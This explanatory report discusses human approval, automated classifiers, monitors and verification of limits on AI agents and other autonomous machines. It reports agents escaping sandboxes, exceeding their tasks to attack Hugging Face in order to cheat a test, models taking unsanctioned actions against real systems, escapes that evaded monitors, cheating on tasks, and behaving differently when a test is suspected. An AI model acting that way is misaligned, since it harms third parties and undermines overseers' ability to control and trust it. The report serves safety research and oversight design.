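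Users seem to review whole plans more carefully than single actions. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of single actions. Some of those rejections must have been matters of taste, but a plan at least gives the user something to think about. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would also help. These make up 0.8% of tool calls, so the user would see about one request for every 125 actions, which is few enough to read. However, a reversible action can still do lasting harm if nobody notices it in time.

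### Automated review

Anthropic responded to careless approval by automating most of the review. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans have started in "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action before it runs. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. It should never approve some actions, such as sending secret data to an outsider, even if the user requests them. In one case inside Anthropic, the classifier blocked Claude from using a role with full administrative control when someone wanted read-only access to billing records.

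To compare this with human review, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks. At one point in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
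| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. Blocking every command that either flagged would have caught 89.6%, so the testers added almost nothing to the classifier. The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is the clearest evidence so far of automation bias in people who supervise agents.

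The testers had less reason to be careful than a programmer at work, since the code wasn't theirs. The comparison also omits how often the testers and the classifier would block a safe command, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Still, a gap of 75 percentage points is too large to be explained by carelessness in a test.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

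Automated review weakens the argument from recovery. If a classifier catches far more of the agent's mistakes than a person does, there is little reason left to require human approval for routine actions. But a flaw in the classifier, like a shared fault in the hospital's pumps, could affect thousands of users at once. When the AI safety company Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's classifier with artificial examples, the classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

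Anthropic keeps a role for people in two cases. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and Claude can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This sends the most suspicious sessions to the weaker reviewer, although a user who knows something has gone wrong may read more carefully. Anthropic also recommends that users themselves review Claude's actions when those actions make high-stakes changes to live systems. This is close to the panel's rule, and the experiment with the testers gives little reason to expect it to work unless such reviews are rare.

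### Do agents keep to their limits?

All of these arrangements assume that the agent will stay within them. A machine at level 4 on the panel's scale cannot move itself to level 7, but an agent with general tools may find a way to do so.

Developers often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and networks the agents can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

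Rates like these depend heavily on what counts as a breach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which something outside a weakened sandbox would help the agent finish a routine task. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but they went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models did. This is encouraging for a company that cares only about what an agent does with forbidden material, but not for one that needs the agent to stay inside the sandbox.

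The most serious known failure is the July 2026 incident, which arose from a cybersecurity test on which OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but according to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them communicated and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. Many had been working on tasks that unintended flaws in the test made impossible. The attacking agents mainly aimed to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat, and they joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task.

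Nobody had authorised any of these agents to direct others, but one handed out about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and the agents that accepted its assignments often passed work on. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

Two facts make the incident somewhat less alarming as a guide to ordinary products. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype the company never intended to release. Greenblatt (2026) writes, in a summary of the full investigation, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. However, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

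Anthropic's models have broken limits outside the laboratory too. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed the model internet access, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

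Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a set-up mistake had left them connected, so these cases are weaker evidence that the models were unwilling to respect a limit. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

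The rate appears to be much lower in ordinary work. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found departures from permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses, all aimed at finishing the user's task. But ten million responses could still include up to 1,000 such cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, the evaluation organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

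### Task risk and willingness

The panel based its limit on the risk of the task, but most of the danger from an agent can come from what it does while carrying out the task. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, and a wrong answer would have harmed nobody.

The expected loss from giving an agent a task has two parts:

expected loss = loss from poor choices within the limit + *v* × *L*

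Here *v* is the probability that the agent goes beyond its limit, and *L* is the average loss when it does. *L* depends on what the agent can reach, which may include systems unrelated to its task. Suppose the travel agent's poor bookings cost an average of $5 per trip. If it goes beyond its limit on one trip in 10,000 and does $1 million of damage to the company's main systems, that adds an average of $100 per trip. The agent's willingness to respect the limit then matters 20 times as much as its skill at booking flights. If it works from a separate account where it can lose at most $2,000, the $100 falls to 20 cents or less.

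An agent's limits should depend on its willingness to ask for approval as well as on the risk of the task. This willingness matters most where the agent could reach something valuable. An agent that is supposed to ask for approval but doesn't reliably do so is already working at the observer level, even if its certificate lists a different level.

Willingness is much harder to establish than task risk, though. It can change from one version to the next, as the fall from 39% to 3.1% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 shows, so a result for one version can't justify a limit for another. It also depends on the situation, since an agent that behaves well on possible tasks may misbehave on impossible ones. And a model may behave better when it identifies a situation as a likely test than it does in actual use.

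These doubts apply more to good results than to bad ones. If an agent breaks its limits in a test, a company has good reason to reduce its permissions at once. Passing a test is weaker evidence, and shouldn't be enough by itself to give the agent access to something it could badly damage.

Developers can also make agents more willing to stay within their limits. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures reduced how often Claude models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. These included describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a way to report weaknesses. This suggests that some breaches happen because nobody has told the agent clearly where the limit is. A clear description would have helped less with the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which knew they were outside their task. The company has to restrict what agents like those can reach.

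## How can a limit be verified?

Verifying a limit means checking both that the machine keeps to it and that the limit is right. For the morphine pump, the first means that the pump never restarts the morphine by itself, and the second means that leaving the restart to a nurse does less harm than letting the pump do it. These need separate checks because a pump can keep perfectly to a bad limit, or a software bug can make it break a good one.

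Engineers can sometimes prove the first claim mathematically. The second depends on patients, nurses and sensors, so it needs data.

### A simple monitor for a complex machine

Nobody can check everything a complex controller might do, especially if it contains a neural network. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) explains that a network trained to recognise people has no complete specification to check it against, and that no method gives hard evidence that it will work in every situation. Designers therefore usually make something other than the controller responsible for safety. The last layer of defence can be a very simple device that engineers build and check by traditional methods.

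In runtime assurance, a simple monitor of this kind watches the complex controller while it works. Each check goes like this:

1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor calculates the worst state the machine could reach before the next check.
3. If a simple backup controller could still keep the machine safe from that state, the monitor lets the action through.
4. If not, the backup takes over at once.
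5. The complex controller gets control back when the machine is well away from danger.

The monitor has to switch to the backup before the machine crosses the boundary, while the backup can still succeed. Auto GCAS works in much the same way on fighter aircraft, but it takes over from a human pilot instead of a complex controller.

Suppose a neural network is driving a warehouse robot towards a wall, and the backup simply brakes. Let *v* be the robot's speed, *a* its greatest acceleration, *b* its braking and *t* the time between checks. In the worst case, the robot speeds up until the next check and only then brakes, so

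distance needed = *v* × *t* + *a* × *t*² / 2 + (*v* + *a* × *t*)² / (2 × *b*)

The first two terms add up to the distance the robot covers before the next check, and the last is its braking distance. At a speed of 2 metres per second, with acceleration of 1 m/s², braking of 2 m/s² and a check every tenth of a second, the robot needs about 1.31 metres to stop. The monitor brakes whenever the wall is closer than that, regardless of how good the neural network is.

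### What a proof covers

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a design meets a precise specification. For the robot, a short proof shows that if there is enough room to stop at one check, the monitor's rule guarantees enough room at the next, and so on for as long as the robot runs. The proof covers every starting speed and everything the network could do, which test driving could not.

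A computer can check the pump's limit. Suppose the pump's software depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the sensor is attached and whether a nurse has confirmed a restart, which gives about a million combinations (2²⁰). A program called a model checker can go through all the combinations the pump can reach and look for any route from "stopped" to "running" without the nurse's confirmation. It either finds one, which is a bug, or shows that none exists.

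Engineers can enforce a level 4 limit in the same way, with a gate that blocks any action a person hasn't chosen. The link that sends clearances to aircraft, for example, could accept only those a controller has entered. But the proof has to cover every route by which the machine can act. If the business travel agent needs approval to pay through the booking system but can also read the company's card number in a shared file, a proof about the booking system is of little use. Carey's proposal to make shutdown depend on one small, verified part of the system has the same difficulty.

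A proof also covers only what is in the specification. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, wrote that nobody could yet turn written standards into formal specifications for a tool to check, and that most standards said little or nothing about autonomy or uncertainty. A person has to translate a rule such as "stop the morphine when breathing slows" into a number of breaths and a number of seconds. If either number is wrong, a pump proven to meet the specification will still stop the morphine at the wrong time.

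### When the monitor cannot sense a change

The robot's proof holds only if its brakes work as well as the engineers measured. On a wet floor, they might slow it by only 1 metre per second each second. The robot then needs about 2.41 metres to stop, but its monitor still waits until the wall is 1.31 metres away, and the robot hits the wall at about 1.5 metres per second. The mathematics is correct, but the monitor cannot sense that the floor is wet, so it keeps applying a rule for a dry one.

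A bad sensor can also make a monitor's assumptions false. A laser rangefinder may fail to detect a glass wall, and a monitor that relies on the same rangefinder as the controller will miss the wall too. Similarly, a monitor on the 737 MAX would not have caught MCAS's error if it had used the same faulty sensor reading. A monitor therefore needs its own source of information about anything that could make its assumptions false.

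One solution is to assume the worst and always brake at 2.41 metres. This is safe but makes the robot slow, and useless in narrow aisles. Schneider and colleagues want machines to estimate the current risk and their own abilities instead of relying on worst-case assumptions. The robot could measure the floor's grip and use the shorter distance when the floor is dry. However, its safety would then depend on the grip measurement. If that takes a camera and a second neural network, the monitor is no longer simple, and the engineers again have to verify a complex system. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to identify all the relevant risk factors and combine them into a boundary between safe and unsafe. Until someone does, it seems best to assume the floor is wet unless a reliable sensor indicates that it is dry.

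The backup also has to be safe. A robot can brake, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air.

AI agents are even harder to monitor, because most of the harm they could do can't be calculated with a formula the way the robot's stopping distance can. Simple software can easily enforce a spending limit, but not a rule like "Don't attack other people's computers". Developers therefore commonly use a second AI model to review what the agent does, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

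AISI tested how well such monitors work by having models try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that in the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an escape that the monitor missed. The researchers had turned off the model's safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that took the most complicated actions. The results show what the model can do when asked to escape, not how often it would try in ordinary use. But a monitor that misses this many escapes can't serve the same purpose as the robot's braking rule.

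Monitors that read an agent's reasoning also have a problem, because the more a model can work out without writing it down, the less there is to read. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. For earlier models, the figure was at most 6 minutes. The report concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some of them faster than the researchers expected.

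### Testing for rare failures

Without a proof, engineers have to test. Suppose a machine passes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%, and it is very close to

upper bound = 3 / *n*

After 300 trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If a hospital's pumps stop the morphine ten times a day in total, and each stop counts as a trial, 30,000 trials would take more than eight years. A single failure among them would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,300.

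Aviation engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Showing this by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying day and night.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that such long testing cannot be avoided. Having separate teams write two versions of the program is the most tempting shortcut, but it fails because different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. If each version fails once in 30,000 hours, testing each takes only 90,000 hours, and if the failures are independent, both versions will fail in the same hour only once in 900 million hours. But if just 1% of one version's failures coincide with a failure of the other, both will fail together once in 3 million hours, which is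 300 times as often. To rule this out, engineers would have to test the pair for about as long as they had hoped to avoid.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another 1,000, if people had no particular reason to trust it beforehand. Stronger confidence has to come from something other than the test, such as a simple design or long experience with similar programs. They recommended against building systems whose safety depends on complex software being extremely reliable. Two ways to avoid that dependence are a simple monitor and a limit at level 4, provided the person really does catch errors.

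The trials also have to resemble real use. Running the same easy case 30,000 times is hardly better than running it once. Engineers who know which cases are dangerous can save time by testing those. Suppose a machine handles aircraft, one case in 1,000 involves a storm, and the machine can fail only in storms. Then 3,000 storm trials without a failure show that it fails in fewer than one in a million cases overall. If it can also fail in a way nobody has thought of, the calculation is wrong, and the test results won't show the error.

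### What 271 million driverless miles show

Waymo's robotaxis probably have the best real-world record of any machine that makes high-risk decisions by itself. Waymo compares the cars' crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with those of human drivers in the same five areas, adjusting for where in each city its cars drive.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
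|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

This is convincing for injuries. Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. The human figure includes an adjustment for crashes not reported to the police, but without it the cars would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes.

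Waymo did the analysis itself, though it used public crash reports and published its data. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US group that insurers fund, supports the general result. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, IIHS counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), that was 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same places from 2021 to 2024. In Austin, however, the cars had a higher crash rate than people. Waymo's newer figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes, but they cover other years and a different kind of crash, so both results can be right.

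Deaths are too rare for the same comparison. If human drivers have, as a round figure, one fatal crash per 100 million miles on comparable roads, then by the rule of 3/*n*, Waymo's cars would have to drive 300 million miles without one to show a lower rate. Even 271 million miles without a fatal crash would fall just short, and a single fatal crash, whoever was at fault, would raise the distance needed to about 470 million. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough to test for deaths separately. The large drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely, but it is only indirect evidence.

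The record is also limited to the conditions in which the cars drove. It leaves out freeways, where Waymo has few miles, and none of the cities gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) similarly noted that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Because the figures exclude freeways, they couldn't have predicted the incidents that led California to bar Waymo from freeways, and those incidents don't contradict the figures.

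The benefit is uneven even within the cities. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The analysis also combines many versions of the software. This is reasonable for measuring the cars' effect on road safety so far, but it can't show that the next version will be as safe.

### Surprising each person once

If a limit relies on a person to catch the machine's errors, verifying it requires testing the person too. For example, Schneider and colleagues report that researchers often doubt whether handing control from a car back to its driver works in practice, because drivers may need more time to take in the situation than the car's sensors can give them.

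Because people often miss a first failure and do better on later ones, a realistic trial goes roughly like this:

1. Recruit people who do the job, such as ward nurses or working controllers.
2. Let them use the machine while it works well, for long enough that they come to trust it.
3. Have the machine make one wrong choice without warning, while everything else looks normal.
4. Record whether each person notices, what they do and how long it takes.
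5. Use different wrong choices for different people, so that the result doesn't depend on one odd case.

Only the first failure measures surprise, so a researcher gets one result per person. To estimate a miss rate *m* to within a margin *e*, with 95% confidence, the number of people needed is

*n* = 1.96² × *m* × (1 − *m*) / *e*²

If about 20% of people miss the failure, estimating that rate to within 10 percentage points requires a sample of 62 people, and estimating it to within 5 points requires 246.

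Comparing two levels of automation takes more participants. If 10% of people miss the failure when the machine suggests and 20% miss it when the machine acts, a researcher needs about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The argument for level 4 depends on this recovery gap, but 400 licensed controllers or reactor operators would be very hard to find, which helps explain why there is so little evidence on experts.

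People who come to a simulator for a study also expect something to go wrong. A better method is to plant harmless errors in ordinary work, as airports do when they insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. Anthropic's false permission requests to its testers were similar. A hospital could set off a pump alarm beside an empty bed at three in the morning and time the nurse's response. Staff who know about such drills may become more alert in general. This benefits patients, but the hospital then has to keep running the drills for the measurement to stay valid.

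These trials should focus on slow responders, because the National Research Council panel warned about relying on the median. We can compare two hypothetical designs in a case where a controller has 60 seconds to correct a bad turn.

| Design | Median response | Share who take over 60 seconds or never respond |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 seconds | 10% |
| B | 30 seconds | 2% |

Design A is faster for the typical controller but leads to five times as many failures to recover. Making the quickest half of controllers even quicker would improve A's median without preventing any accidents. A researcher also has to count the people who never noticed, because averaging response times only for those who responded can make a design look faster by leaving out its slowest users.

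A trial needs surprisingly many people to show how common slow responders are. Ten volunteers who all respond quickly are almost no evidence about the slowest 5% of people. If 59 people all respond within 60 seconds, there is 95% confidence that at least 95% of similar people would. The same confidence about at least 99% of similar people requires 299 people to all respond within 60 seconds.

### AI models that recognise a test

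An ordinary machine, such as a medical pump, behaves differently in tests than in real use only if someone programs it to, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. An AI model may do so without anyone having planned it.

When AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. 凤凰网 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

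Test evidence could be much weaker if the model suspects that it is being tested. Suppose a company runs 3,000 tests and the model never breaks its limit. Dividing three by the number of runs would normally give an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the rate of breaches. If the model suspected a test in 96% of the runs, only 120 runs show how it behaves without that suspicion. The upper bound for that behaviour is three divided by 120, or 2.5%, which is 25 times higher. This calculation is pessimistic because it treats the other 2,880 runs as worthless, when a model that suspects a test may behave exactly as it otherwise would.

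Models may behave differently when told they are being tested, but the evidence is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a researcher gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The earlier Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. The results come from a single environment and a few days' work, and the researcher calls them very tentative.

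OpenAI found the opposite pattern in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. A model that misjudges what the testers want may therefore look more dangerous than it is.

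No standard adjustment can correct for a model's awareness that it is being tested, so a developer has to measure the effect on each model. Anthropic measured how common this awareness was in an audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge found signs in the model's internal activity that it was treating the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice. The share was between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. This criticism is fair, because an outsider can't tell from the 43% figure whether to trust the test results more or less.

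Bad behaviour in a test should still count against a model. AISI investigated an incident in which Mythos 5 attacked real people's systems during one of its evaluations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that its justifications were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model seems to think nothing is real.

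Before relying on a good test result, a developer should show that the model behaves the same way when nothing suggests it is being tested. The best comparison is with records of ordinary use, though these contain few of the rare situations that testers most want to know about.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

None of these methods can justify a limit on its own. A safety case combines them by listing the claims that must be true and giving evidence for each. One for the pump might look like this.

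| Claim | Main evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The pump never restarts the morphine by itself | Proof of the control logic, and tests of the finished pump | The finished software differs from the version in the proof |
| It stops the morphine when breathing slows | Trials with simulated and real patients | The sensor mistakes movement for breathing |
| Eight breaths a minute is the right threshold | Patient records | The hospital's patients change |
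| A nurse arrives within three minutes | Unannounced drills, day and night | The hospital cuts its night staff |
| Nurses restart the morphine more safely than the pump would | A comparison of their errors in the same cases | The software improves, or nurses lose practice |

The first two rows cover whether the pump keeps to its limit, and the rest cover whether the limit is right. The third column is the most useful for an inspector because it lists what to recheck later.

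The argument can be no stronger than its weakest necessary part. If nobody knows how quickly the nurses arrive, thousands of extra bench tests would not make up for it. Small doubts also add up. If a case depends on five independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only about 77%.

Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a new version of its software is ready for the road, and later checks that decision against mileage results. This order is right because a new version has no road mileage yet, and a safety case can draw on simulation and closed-course tests before anyone is at risk.

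The main objection to relying on a safety case is that the company selling the machine usually writes it, and people who set out to argue that something is safe tend to find that it is. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An independent reviewer should therefore try to disprove each claim and have access to the raw data. Fisher and colleagues' definition of certification requires an independent body to check that a system complies with the rules.

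### Raising and lowering a limit in use

After deployment, lowering a limit should require much weaker evidence than raising it, at least where waiting for a person does little harm. A hospital that lowers a limit without good reason gives its nurses extra work for a few weeks, but patients may die if it raises one without good reason.

A machine that breaks its limit even once should lose some of its authority until someone finds out why. The cause determines the remedy. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, one car speeds because it has the wrong speed limit, and another because speeding seems the only way to avoid a crash. The first car needs better data, while the second may need a different rule.

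A hospital can check errors within the limit by comparing the number it sees with the number it expected. Suppose the safety case assumes one wrong stop in 10,000 uses, and three occur in the first 5,000. The expected number was 0.5, and if the assumed rate were right, three or more would occur only about 1.4% of the time. If patients can safely wait for a nurse, the hospital has ample reason to go back to nurse approval while it investigates, even though the result doesn't prove that the pump is worse than it thought. If a stop is too urgent to wait for a nurse, the hospital should add a backup alarm or stop using that pump.

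Changes such as a new group of patients, a software update or slower responses in drills should prompt a review before anything goes wrong. Some of the old evidence may still be valid after an update, such as the proof of the restart rule if the engineers changed only the display. But if they retrained a neural network, they should assume that its error rate has changed until they have measured it again.

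To raise a limit, the hospital first needs a record of what the machine would have done by itself. With a machine at level 4, staff can build this record by storing every suggestion and comparing it with what later happened to the patient. They shouldn't count a suggestion as right just because a nurse accepted it, since people accept many wrong ones. If the new limit requires an error rate below 1 in 10,000, the hospital needs about 30,000 comparable cases with no errors, or more if it finds an error.

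The hospital should also decide in advance how much evidence to collect. If it tests the data ten times as they accumulate and raises the limit as soon as one result is significant at the 5% level, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 19%.

Even a perfect record at level 4 measures the machine's errors only while a person is still making the decisions. At level 7, nurses will pay less attention and may recover from fewer errors. The hospital therefore has to repeat its recovery trials at level 7, starting with a few pumps on one ward, before it extends the permission to all 400.
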